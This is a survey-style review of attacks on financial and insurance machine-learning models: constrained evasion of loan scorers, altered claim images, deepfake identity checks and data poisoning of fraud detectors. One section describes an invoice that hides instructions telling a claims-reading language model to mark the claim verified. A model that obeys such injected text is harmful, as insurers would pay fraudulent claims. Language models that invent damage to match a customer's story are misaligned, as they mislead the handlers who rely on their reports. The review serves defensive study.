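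The benchmark uses four public data sets: Lending Club loans, online card payments from the IEEE-CIS competition, simulated card payments called Sparkov, and the European card data with abstract features that Fok's team also used. It takes a 10% sample of each and keeps a fifth of that sample for testing. It covers a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages those two with a logistic regression, but applies the constrained attack only to the neural network. The table shows how many of the neural network's decisions the attack changed while keeping the record valid.

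| Data | Test records (approx.) | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Validity restored in every round | Validity restored and mask applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending Club loans | 26,800 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 11,800 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov payments | 25,900 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the European card data the attack changed no decisions at all, but that test set contains only about ten frauds.

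The constrained attack changed the decision on about one loan in nine. The 3.7 figure is low because an attack that ignores the rules seldom obeys them by accident. A lender who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that its model was almost immune. The version of CAPGD that Simonetto and colleagues published already repairs records during the search, so the 3.7 comes from a weaker attack than researchers already had.

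The mask takes options away from the attacker, but it raised the count of changed loan decisions with a valid record from 2,071 to 2,832. The increase came from more of the records being valid, not from a stronger attack. Without the mask, 73% of the changed decisions came with a valid record, which implies about 2,830 changed decisions in total, the same as with the mask. The mask probably kept the program away from fields such as the number of open accounts, which cannot exceed the total number of accounts.

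On the IEEE-CIS payments the mask had the opposite effect. It reduced the number of decisions the attack changed from about 198, 94 of them with a valid record, to four, or about one payment in 2,700.

### Fields that predict and fields that applicants control

The mask makes such a difference because an attack can use only those fields that the applicant controls and the model also relies on. In a logistic regression this is easy to calculate. If field *i* has weight *wᵢ*, the most an attacker can lower the score, before the model turns it into a probability, is

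ε × Σ *mᵢ*|*wᵢ*|.

Suppose income has a weight of −0.8, loan amount 0.5 and past defaults 2.0, and ε is 0.1. An applicant who can alter the first two can lower his score by 0.13. If he could also alter the credit bureau's record of his past defaults, he could lower it by 0.33. An applicant whose score is 0.1 above the refusal line can therefore get the loan by altering only his income and loan amount, but one who is 0.2 above it would also have to alter the bureau's record.

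This explains the two effects of the mask better than it explains the gap between loans and payments. The loan model was weak even before the attack. *FraudBench* measures how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones with PR-AUC, which averages the share of flagged cases that are truly bad as the model flags more and more cases. The loan model scored 0.308, while random ranking would score about 0.20. A weak model tends to leave many applicants close to the threshold, where a small lie is enough to change the decision. Under attack the score fell to 0.105, about as low as it can go when a fifth of loans default, so the model ranked nearly all the defaulters as safer than the people who repaid.

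The payment results may also be too reassuring. The program stores a category such as card type as a row of zeros with a single one, and restores validity by picking the largest number. With a budget of 0.1, the original category's number always stays the largest, so the attack can never change the card type. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, studied the same IEEE-CIS payments and assumed that the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type, all of which are categories.

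### Which changed decisions an applicant would want

FraudBench counts a changed decision in either direction as a success, even if the altered record causes a good borrower to be refused. No applicant would want that result, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 2,832 changed in each direction. A competitor or vandal might want good borrowers refused, but would need to alter other people's applications.

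Simonetto and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only loans that the model should refuse. Before the attack, their five neural networks correctly refused 66% to 70% of these Lending Club loans. After the full attack, which adds a slower search when CAPGD fails, two networks refused less than 1%, two others refused 2% and 8%, and the fifth still refused 54%. An older attack that also respected constraints had left all five refusal rates unchanged, which is another reason not to trust a model just because it withstood one attack.

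All of these are white-box tests. A loan applicant usually gets one decision and perhaps a reason for it. If he merely guesses that a higher income helps, he will manipulate the model less effectively than someone who knows how it works.

Lenders also use tree-based models such as XGBoost, which have no gradient for CAPGD to follow. FraudBench attacked these with Square Attack, which needs only the model's answers but was not constrained to produce valid records. On the loan data, it changed about 2,800 of the neural network's decisions and 290 of XGBoost's. This agrees only weakly with the better performance of some tree models in fraud detection. On the European card data, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's decisions.

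A budget in standard deviations also poorly reflects an applicant's real limits. Typing an income of £90,000 is no harder than typing £45,000. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the distance with the attacker's cost *c*, added up over the fields he changes. In their model, he attacks if his gain *g* minus *c* is at least some minimum profit. If nobody checks income, *c* is close to zero. If the lender requires a payslip and a forged one costs £200, the lie may still be profitable for a £10,000 loan but not for a £150 overdraft.

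This changes which applications the lender should protect. Kireev and colleagues found that defences that treat every case as equally important can make a model less robust against attackers who target the most valuable ones. However, they assumed generous access, letting the attacker change 28 of the 33 features in their data on home-loan applicants.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence, as with transaction sequences, is adversarial training. In September 2026, Niewzwaag and colleagues tested how well it protects a model against types of attack absent from its training. They used the Lending Club loans described above and let the attacker change the stated income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and utilisation, loan purpose and postcode.

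They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, adapted to tables. Each training set with adversarial examples was 80% original applications and 20% altered ones. They altered applications with four methods. FGSM moves every permitted field by a fixed amount in one step, while PGD takes many small steps and gave nearly the same results. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some fields to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories.

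The table shows the share of defaulters the transformer caught.

| Training data | Unaltered applications | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 76% | 66% | 51% | 74% |
| With FGSM examples | 68% | 94% | 65% | 66% |
| With DeepFool examples | 72% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| With salt-and-pepper examples | 73% | 63% | 47% | 70% |
| With a mixture | 75% | 95% | 76% | 73% |

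DeepFool reduced the share of defaulters caught by an undefended model from 76% to 51%. That is serious but much milder than what Simonetto and colleagues found. One reason may be that the fields the attacker couldn't change included interest rate, the numerical field most strongly correlated with repayment.

Training on FGSM helped most against FGSM and partly against DeepFool, which also uses the gradient. It didn't help against salt-and-pepper noise. The drop from 74% to 66% occurs partly because the model flags fewer people overall, but ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, shows no improvement either (0.858 against 0.864). For a lender worried about fraud, the DeepFool column probably matters more, because random extreme values resemble data errors more than lies chosen to get a loan.

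The 94% is suspicious because a model should not find it easier to spot defaulters after they have lied than before. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM moves the fields by a fixed amount and the model learns to recognise the shift. The experiment also altered only the defaulters' records, so any sign of alteration identified a defaulter. In practice, some people who later repay surely round up their incomes too, which would make the signal much weaker. FraudBench's results may have the same flaw, since adversarial training raised the PR-AUC on attacked loans from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the original model's score on honest applications.

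Training on the mixture of attacks gave the most even protection, and the pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment on data from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender. But the tests used only attacks from that mixture, so they don't show how well the model would resist a new one.

Adversarial training can also make a model useless. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five loan networks, and two became far more robust. One of these went from refusing 8% of bad loans under attack to refusing about 70%. A third network improved only to 10%. The other two failed even on honest applications, where one refused 16% of bad loans and the other refused none. A lender that uses this defence therefore has to test the retrained model on unaltered applications and on attacks it wasn't trained on.

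### Misstated risks in insurance

Insurance applications are similar, except that the model usually sets a price as well as deciding whether to accept the customer. A driver chooses what to write for annual mileage, overnight parking and main driver, but the insurer can look up the car and perhaps the driving record. If *p*(*x*) is the premium for true answers and *p*(*x′*) the premium for altered ones, the driver saves *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x′*) every year. The driver doesn't need to cross a threshold to benefit, so even a small lie can save some money.

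A policyholder may have to defend his answers when he claims, whereas a borrower already has the money when the lender discovers the lie. A driver who states 6,000 miles a year instead of 12,000 might save £80 on his annual premium. If he has a 5% chance of a £5,000 claim each year, and the insurer checks the mileage and refuses payment in a fifth of such cases, the lie costs him an average of £50 a year, which is less than he saves. If the insurer refused payment in half of such cases, the lie would cost him £125, which is more than he saves.

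Customers also shape their claims history, which the insurer uses to set later premiums. In a bonus-malus system, a driver who claims moves to a more expensive class and one who doesn't gets a discount, so some drivers pay for minor damage themselves. *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (2026) cites substantial empirical and theoretical work on this behaviour and models how drivers would decide what to report when two insurers compete for them.

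A badly designed pricing model can reward a customer for making an additional small claim. *Can a small additional claim lower the premium?* (2026) gives an example in which such a claim reduces the loss that the model predicts. This could happen because a small claim lowers the customer's average claim size. If a second, minor claim raises the expected number of claims a year from 0.15 to 0.20 but lowers their expected size from £6,000 to £4,000, the predicted annual cost falls from £900 to £800. A customer who noticed this could profit without lying, so fraud checks would find nothing wrong and the insurer would have to correct the pricing formula.

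It is harder to establish how common false answers are. Insurers mostly discover them when investigating a claim, so a count of detected cases leaves out most people who lied but never claimed. Suspicious patterns can also have innocent explanations. For example, a driver who reports half of last year's mileage may have started working from home.

*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) studies this problem in American health insurance. The government pays private Medicare insurers more for members with certain diagnoses, and the insurers themselves report the diagnoses. Insurers that report high rates of these diagnoses attribute them to better care. The researchers built a baseline from patients in the traditional government scheme, where nobody gains by adding a diagnosis. They examined two conditions that raise payments and two that don't, and estimated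 significantly high rates of misreporting for both of the conditions that raise payments. An alternative estimator gave high rates for all four, including the two where insurers had nothing to gain, so it was probably counting real differences between patients as misreporting.

This is good evidence that people misreport when money depends on it. But the misreporting here is by companies that report on thousands of patients, so its rate is a poor guide to how many drivers understate their mileage.

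### Changing the record without lying

An honest applicant can also change the model's inputs. If he pays off a credit card before applying, his credit utilisation falls, the record is accurate, and he may be a better risk. If he borrows from his brother to pay it off and returns the money a month later, the record is still accurate but his risk hasn't changed. If he states an income he doesn't have, he is committing fraud. The model receives similar changes in all three cases, so the lender cannot distinguish them from the score alone.

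The experiments count honest changes to an application as well as false answers. *FraudBench* lists the loan's amount and term among the fields a borrower can influence, but these are requests and cannot be false. Someone who gets approved after asking for $9,200 instead of $10,000 has accepted a smaller loan, possibly just as the lender intended. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the borrower alter his card balance, which he usually cannot invent but can pay down. The figure of one loan in nine therefore measures how sensitive the model is, and the share open to fraud is presumably lower.

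Applicants have the most freedom when they answer in free text. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, used borrowers' descriptions of peer-to-peer loans and found that small wording changes that kept the meaning could substantially alter a model's output. Choosing one synonym over another is not lying, so if a lender's decision depends on such choices, the weakness is in the model and the lender has little reason to blame the applicant.

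Lenders can respond by using fewer fields that applicants can easily change, because a field that predicted default well in old data may stop doing so once applicants know the lender uses it. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) models a market in which borrowers can see how much data a lender collects. In the model, the more data the lender uses, the more borrowers manipulate their digital profiles, which makes both the data and the lending decisions worse. The lender therefore does best to limit the data it uses, even if more would cost nothing.

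### Checking the answers

Unlike adversarial training, verification prevents the attacker from changing a field. If the lender gets income from an employer or a tax record, the mask for that field becomes 0 and the attack program can't alter it. In the small logistic regression above, verifying income would leave only the loan amount to adjust, and the applicant could lower his score by 0.05 instead of 0.13. This protection doesn't depend on which attack program he uses or whether the lender has seen it before.

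Simple range checks are much weaker. FraudBench tested one that capped values at three standard deviations from the average, and the PR-AUC on attacked loans stayed at 0.105. An attack that moves each field by a tenth of a standard deviation will hardly ever reach that limit. Comparing fields with each other is more promising. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend consistency rules and checks against outside sources, especially for the fields that influence the model most. A consistency rule could catch their own attack, which adjusts income and the debt-to-income ratio as if they were independent, although doubling one's income with the same debts should halve the ratio.

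Checking every applicant's income is slow, and applicants can forge documents. A lender could limit the work by scoring each application twice, once with the stated income and once with a cautious estimate for the applicant's occupation. It would ask for proof only if the two decisions differed. The same income might then need no proof for a small loan to someone with a long clean record but full proof for a large one. This would still be harder on self-employed people and others with irregular earnings, because their true income is more likely to differ from the estimate and is harder to document.

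## Falsified insurance claims, altered images and forged documents

Lenders that ask for payslips and insurers that ask for repair invoices usually receive them as images. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists other images that firms now accept, including those of passports, cheques and damaged cars. A claimant can alter every pixel of a photograph and almost any result is still a valid image, so attacks from image research need much less adapting for these images than for transfers or loan applications.

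### A mammogram altered to support a claim

*Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, *Risks*, 2023) works through an example from health insurance. The insurer uses a model to classify tumours in mammograms as benign or malignant, and pays more for malignant ones. A policyholder with a benign tumour, or somebody acting for her, alters the image so that the model classifies the tumour as malignant.

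The model was a convolutional neural network, which detects small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones. The images came from MIAS, a public collection of 323 mammograms. The researchers used the 116 that showed an abnormality, 64 benign and 52 malignant, and added rotated copies to enlarge the dataset. The article reports the accuracy on test images as 97% in one place and 95.9% in another.

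They attacked the model with PGD, the method of many small steps that Niewzwaag's team also used on loan applications. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, it looks for a change δ that solves

maximise loss(*y*, *f*(*x* + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

Here the budget ε applies to each pixel. Unlike the attack on loan applications, this one needs no mask and no step to restore validity.

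| Budget ε | Model's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no attack) | 95.9% |
| 0.001 | 92.7% |
| 0.003 | 82.1% |
| 0.005 | 69.1% |
| 0.010 | 51.2% |
| 0.015 | 43.1% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a budget of 0.005 lets an attacker change each pixel by little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white, which few people would notice. Amerirad and colleagues point out that larger changes fool the model more often but are easier for a trained eye to spot. They report no test with radiologists, so it's unclear how large a change can be before the risk of detection outweighs the gain for the attacker.

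They also tried a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to any image. In some of their examples, the model was more confident in its wrong answer than it had been in the right one. Unfortunately, they give no success rate for this attack. A universal pattern would suit organised fraud better, because one person with the skill to compute it could sell it to many claimants.

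The example shows that such a model is fragile, but it is weaker evidence about insurance fraud. The table counts errors in both directions, including malignant tumours classified as benign, which would not help a claimant. The attack is also white-box, and the altered file has to arrive unchanged because, according to the article, rotating an image or changing its lighting can undo the effect. The accuracies in the table are consistent with a test set of 123 images, more than the 116 originals, so the test set probably includes rotated copies. If the training set held other copies of the same mammograms, the accuracy before the attack is inflated.

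The bigger obstacle is that an insurer paying for cancer treatment would normally expect a biopsy report and hospital bills as well as a scan. A dishonest doctor could supply those documents, but could also write a false diagnosis without altering the image.

Amerirad and colleagues discuss two families of technical defence. Heuristic defences, such as adversarial training, have worked in experiments but offer no guarantee. Certified defences come with a proof that they withstand certain attacks, but seldom scale to large models. Their own advice is mostly organisational. They want insurers to run "sensitivity audits", which examine how a model's result depends on its inputs and assumptions, and to read the image together with the patient's other medical data. They tested none of these remedies. For this fraud, the other medical data would probably contribute most to detection.

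### Perturbations, fakes and real pictures with false stories

People often call all manipulated claim images "adversarial", although they work in different ways and call for different defences.

| | Computed perturbation | Fake or edited picture | Real picture with a false story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is false | The model's reading of the image | The damage in the picture | The cause, date or owner of the damage |
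| What the attacker needs | The model or a good surrogate | A consumer editing tool | A camera or a search engine |
| Whom it has to fool | The model | The model and anyone who looks | Whoever checks the circumstances |
| Would a more robust image model help? | Yes | Only if it also detects fakes | No |

When a claimant sends a real photograph of an old dent and says the damage happened yesterday, the image model correctly finds a dent. The lie is the date given elsewhere in the claim file, which is comparable to a false income on a loan application. If a model then scores the whole file and approves it, the claimant has carried out an evasion attack without altering the image.

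*The White Lie Effect*, a press release from the British insurer Admiral, gives examples of both altered images and false stories. One claimant used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Another edited the number plate in a picture of a damaged car to claim for it twice. Others sent photographs of damaged luggage found on the internet, or said that injuries from extreme sports came from walking accidents. Admiral says many of the manipulated images are amateurish.

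### What insurers reported for 2025

British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to Association of British Insurers (ABI) figures reported in LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. Exaggerated loss was the most common type, with 26,900 cases, or 29%. Staged or invented incidents rose 30% in a year to about 5,600. The claims are categorised by what the claimant lied about, so the figures don't show how many included a fake picture.

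Individual insurers say more about altered images but seldom report how many they find. Aviva (2026) found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025 across its brands. It reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance, but doesn't say how many. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraud, up 71% from 2024, and attributes the rise to more exaggeration and better detection. Allianz UK identified more than 34,200 suspected cases and prevented losses of almost £174 million (Recamara, 2026). That is about £5,100 a case, compared with Aviva's £12,700, which suggests that the two companies count different things.

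The only figure for the share of fake claims containing AI-made evidence comes from Zurich UK and Quantexa, which sells fraud analytics. According to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*, they found that organised gangs had used generative AI to fabricate evidence in one in five fake claims. Zurich detected 4,359 fraudulent claims in 12 months, so if the share applies to all of them, about 870 involved AI. TechRadar doesn't explain how Zurich identified AI-made evidence.

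Vendor surveys are even less useful. In Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026), 99% of insurers said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, but an insurer that had seen only one in ten years could also say yes. The law firm Hogan Lovells cites a more specific figure from the software company AppZen, which reported that AI-made receipts accounted for around 14% of fraudulent expense claims in September 2025.

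Neither Aviva nor Admiral mentions a perturbation computed against a model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one would leave an ordinary-looking photograph and a paid claim. But few fraudsters are likely to use this method, because they would need a copy of the insurer's model, or something close to it, to achieve what an editing app does in a minute. An edited photograph also convinces a human adjuster, who would still see an undamaged bumper in a perturbed photograph of one.

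### Can anyone tell a fake from a photograph?

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether 136 members of the public and four language models that can read images could tell real from fake in pictures of the kind that claimants send. The researchers collected 200 real photographs in ten categories, including car damage, household damage and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators each produced a new picture from the description, which gave 1,200 fakes.

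People were right 64.8% of the time overall, but on pictures from the two best generators they scored 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than guessing. The AI models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those two generators. A flag from such a model is therefore worth investigating, but a pass is almost no evidence that a picture is real. Because the test included only 200 real photographs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 in every 100,000 honest pictures.

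Experience doesn't seem to help much in spotting manipulated photographs. In *Accidents that never happened*, a report for the actuarial firm Milliman, Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) found that experienced professionals were right about half the time when judging AI-manipulated photographs of car damage. Off-the-shelf forensic tools gave mixed results.

These tests were harder than an adjuster's job in one respect, because the participants had only the picture. An adjuster can compare the photograph with older ones or ask to see the car. Tan's fakes were also entirely invented, whereas a claimant has to show his own car, with the right plate, colour and earlier scratches. But a fraudster can keep those details correct by editing a genuine photograph of his car.

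A firm that recognises a fake may still pay if it is under pressure to do so. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) describes buyers who used AI to add cracks to pictures of shoes or mould to pictures of durians, and received refunds without returning the goods. One merchant said that when he challenged buyers' pictures, they threatened to post them in a negative review. An insurer has more time and stronger legal remedies than an online shop, but its customers will also complain about delays.

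### Deepfakes at account opening

A customer who opens a bank account remotely usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video. The software makes two checks, which *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) writes as functions. Face verification FV compares the portrait on the document with the face in the video. Liveness detection LD checks that the video *V* shows a live person. If *x* is the victim's portrait, the attacker needs a video for which

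FV(*x*, *V*) = Verified and LD(*V*) = Detected.

A face-swap program can alter live video of an attacker, replacing his face with the victim's while copying his movements. If the bank asks the attacker to turn his head, the false face turns with him. He can hold a screen showing the altered video up to the bank's camera, which specialists call a presentation attack. In an injection attack, he instead replaces the camera's signal with the altered video, for instance through a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a webcam.

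This is still an evasion attack, although the attacker computes no gradient, because a gradient is only one way to find an input that works. The developers of a face-swap program have already done a similar search by making its output resemble a chosen person as closely as possible. The attacker can benefit from that search without knowing any mathematics. One popular program, FaceFusion, represents faces with InsightFace, an open-source toolkit that researchers have also used to build a verification system.

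Identity checks can be deceived in the same three ways as claims. An attacker could compute a perturbation that makes a face matcher mistake one person for another, use a deepfake or forged document, or pay someone to open an account in their own name and hand over the password. Neither face verification nor liveness detection can stop the third method, because the face and passport are genuine.

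In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested whether random instructions expose a live face swap. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, half with FaceFusion and half with DeepFaceLive, all injected through a virtual camera. In each session the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then followed five to nine instructions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. An existing deepfake detector, which had not been trained on footage from either program, scored the video.

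The researchers measured the detector with AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine session. It was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 when averaged over the instructed movements. But smiling and similar expressions made no clear difference, and covering part of the face made FaceFusion harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.840 against 0.910 for sitting still. That may be because FaceFusion has an optional mask that keeps hands in front of the false face, though the team didn't run it with the mask off.

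The complete system let through 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. If a bank with those error rates had 10,000 applicants, 100 of them attackers, it would stop about 97 attackers and turn away about 1,100 honest people, so more than nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. The bank would need another way to check those people, and attackers would probably try that too.

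Attacks also took longer to complete each instruction, with a median of 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 for FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 for genuine users. The delay is a useful extra signal for now, but part of it comes from computing the false face, which a faster graphics card would presumably speed up. The numbers are rough because the test covered only six people and two programs.

Banks can look for evidence outside the picture. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) studies how the phone moves during a selfie. According to the paper, two European technical standards, CEN/TS 18099 and ETSI TS 119 461, emphasise detecting injected video. How far a bank can trust a check that runs on the customer's own phone depends on the environment it runs in. Banks can also read a passport's chip, which holds a portrait signed by the issuing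 state, so an edited photograph of the page is no longer enough to pass the check.

### Instructions hidden in a claim file

Claim files also contain text, and a language model that reads them is vulnerable to prompt injection. Suppose a garage invoice includes an instruction, in tiny, pale type, to treat the claim as verified and recommend payment. A person would probably miss it. But the insurer's software converts the invoice to plain text, where the instruction is as legible as everything else, and adds that text after the insurer's own instructions. The model has been trained to give the insurer's instructions more weight, but this doesn't guarantee that it will treat the invoice only as data.

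Prompt injection is a form of evasion in which the attacker needs neither a gradient nor a surrogate model. The injected instructions can also arrive in customer emails or in documents planted in a knowledge store, though the latter is closer to poisoning. If the model only copies the total from an invoice, a simple rule can compare that total with the itemised prices. If it writes a summary for a claims handler, the handler may approve the claim without opening the invoice. If it can release money, the attacker may be paid before anyone checks the claim.

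Defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text have a poor record against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting its methods to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates close to zero for the majority. A claimant would find this harder because he cannot submit hundreds of versions of an invoice and study the replies, but he could practise on a publicly available model first.

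Limiting what the model can do looks more promising. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) split the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. The other extracts values, such as an amount or a date, from the untrusted documents but cannot take any action. Text in an invoice can therefore corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the plan. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a test suite that included banking and email, compared with 84% without the defence. The defence doesn't prevent misleading summaries, which may be the more immediate risk for many insurers.

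A claimant can sometimes sway a language model without giving it any instructions. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) tested models that write damage reports. The models invented damage to match the customer's description of the incident when they received only that description. With only the photograph, they could detect damage but not locate it. They invented much less when they received the description together with an image on which the damaged areas were outlined. People had checked those outlines, so a system that relies on automatic ones would probably make more mistakes.

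### What adjusters, provenance checks and payment limits stop

Human adjusters add little if they only look at the same picture as the model, but they do much better with other evidence. Admiral rejected one injury claim after dashcam footage showed that nobody had been in the car. Inspecting the car exposes invented damage and makes a computed perturbation pointless. It is less effective against a real dent with a false date, although rust or an old service record may show that the dent is older than claimed. Inspections are also slow and expensive, which is why insurers began accepting photographs.

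Provenance checks try to establish where an image came from. The simplest check is to read the date and device details stored in the file's metadata, but Gaweda and colleagues warn that fraudsters can easily get round this. Tan and colleagues recommend Content Credentials as one part of a wider response. This technical standard attaches a signed record of an image's origin and later edits. A missing record proves little as long as many honest customers' phones don't create one. Even a valid record only shows that a camera took the picture, which may be a photograph of a screen or of old damage. Comparing new photographs with earlier claims and with images on the internet is cruder, but it could have caught both the luggage pictures and the car with two number plates.

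Payment limits can reduce losses even when a model fails to detect any false claims. Suppose an insurer automatically pays claims below £1,000 but sends a random 5% of them to an inspector who always recognises a false one. A fraudster who repeatedly claims £900 would be paid 19 times on average before his first inspection, for a total of £17,100. If the insurer allows each customer only one automatic payment a year, he would need about 20 policies to make the same claims within a year, and each policy requires an identity, premiums and a bank account.

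A £1,000 limit would also put most of the money at stake under human review, judging by the ABI's average of £14,300 per detected fraud. That average probably overstates the size of a typical fraud, because insurers check large claims more closely. The statistics may greatly undercount small false claims, which the model would still decide without human review.

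## Poisoning the data a model learns from

A false claim or fraudulent transfer that gets past a model can end up in its training data labelled as genuine. An outsider can therefore poison a model without breaking into the firm's systems, but only with frauds that the model already accepts. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, can edit the records, the labels or the scoring code directly.

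### Changing records from the inside

An insider who wants a cheap loan needs to change very little of the training data. Suppose a lender has 200,000 past loans, of which 400 went to young dentists in one region, and 60 of those 400 defaulted. If a dishonest analyst relabels 50 of the defaults as repaid, the group's default rate falls from 15% to 2.5%. He has altered only 0.025% of the records, so the model's overall accuracy will barely change. But a model flexible enough to treat the group separately will learn that its members nearly always repay.

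*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) tested a much cruder attack on a model that detects insurance fraud. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street*, flipping 5% of the training labels reduced the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%.

Mislabelling a small percentage of claims can do so much damage because frauds are rare. The results before the attack imply that roughly 8% of the claims were fraudulent. In 10,000 such claims, flipping 5% of the labels at random labels 460 honest claims as fraud and 40 frauds as honest, so nearly four in ten of the claims labelled as fraud are honest. The exact size of the damage is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper gives a fall in overall accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, but its other measures imply an accuracy of about 90% after the attack.

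A firm that tests its models before using them would notice either result, unless the insider had also altered the test data. Random flipping is therefore more useful to a saboteur than to a thief, who wants the model to keep working for everyone else.

### Frauds that enter through retraining

Outsiders can't label the training data themselves, so they have to get the bank to mislabel it. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates how a thief could do this to a detector that the bank retrains every week or two.

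As in Carminati's evasion experiment, the thief can watch a customer's transfers, send money in her name and screen each planned transfer with an Oracle. He chooses amounts and times typical of her. If the Oracle classifies a transfer as fraud, he lowers the amount and tries again, giving up if the theft is no longer worth the trouble. He sends only transfers that the Oracle accepts. If the bank's detector also accepts a transfer, the bank records it as genuine and later retrains the detector on it. The thief returns with more and larger transfers. If the detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and he loses that victim.

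The same transfer is therefore an evasion attack on the day he sends it and a poisoning attack at the next retraining. Biarese points out in *AdvBench*, a master's thesis on the same problem, that any successful evasion also becomes a poisoning attack when the bank regularly retrains its detector.

To see how the threshold moves, suppose the bank's detector uses only one feature, the amount of a first payment to a new account. It blocks payments above the midpoint between the largest "genuine" payment and the smallest "fraud" in its training data. The thief sends £650, then £800, then £880, each to a different account, and the bank retrains the detector after each payment.

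| Training data at each stage | Largest "genuine" payment | Smallest "fraud" | Detector blocks payments above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | £400 | £1,000 | £700 |
| After the £650 theft | £650 | £1,000 | £825 |
| After the £800 theft | £800 | £1,000 | £900 |
| After the £880 theft | £880 | £1,000 | £940 |
| Customer reports only the last theft | £800 | £880 | £840 |
| Customer reports all three thefts | £400 | £650 | £525 |

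The original detector would have blocked the second and third payments. The thief can't push the threshold past £1,000, because the bank still has a confirmed fraud at that amount. If the bank corrects all three labels after a late report from the customer, the threshold falls to £525. This is lower than before the attack, because the bank now has examples of the smaller frauds it used to miss. Most of the damage remains if the bank corrects only the theft she noticed.

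In a real detector, three payments among hundreds of thousands would move the threshold far less.

### What the simulated thieves stole

Paladini and colleagues used transfers from an Italian bank, apparently the same one as in Carminati's experiment and from much the same periods. The thief again trained his Oracle on the older data. The bank trained its detectors on the newer set of 475,767 transfers. About 1% of these were frauds, mostly artificial. In each simulation, the thief attacked 30 customers for up to two months.

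They tested thieves with three levels of knowledge. The black-box thief had the older data and some of his victims' past transfers. The grey-box thief also knew the bank's features and how often it retrained. The white-box thief had an exact copy of the detector. Each thief could be greedy, conservative or in between, depending on how fast he increased the amounts.

The table shows averages over these three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap, much like the midpoint rule in the example above but with many features.

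| Detector | Victims for whom the bank noticed the black-box attack | Stolen by the black-box thief | Stolen by the white-box thief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 89% | €55,000 | €294,000 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | 85% | €53,000 | €274,000 |
| XGBoost | 71% | €187,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 63% | €256,000 | €673,000 |
| Support vector machine | 61% | €291,000 | €920,000 |
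| Neural network | 59% | €267,000 | €502,000 |

The bank never noticed the white-box thief, whose best result was €1.03 million, or about €34,000 per victim. Paladini and colleagues report a detection rate of 55% to 91% for the other two thieves, although the lowest figure in their detailed results is 53%. These two stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and the strategy. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule brought no consistent benefit, as in Carminati's experiment, except against the random forest, where it raised the thief's best result from €65,000 to €105,000.

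The detectors were not lax. They caught at least 90% of ordinary frauds, at the price of flagging 4% to 9% of genuine transfers.

### How much of the theft was due to poisoning?

The thefts grew by 21% to 128% a week in the black-box and grey-box tests, but poisoning is only one possible reason. The thief planned larger amounts in each round anyway. His accepted transfers also became part of the victim's history, which changed her aggregated features and made the next large payment less unusual, even with a detector that the bank hadn't retrained. None of the experiments kept the stolen transfers out of the training data to separate these effects.

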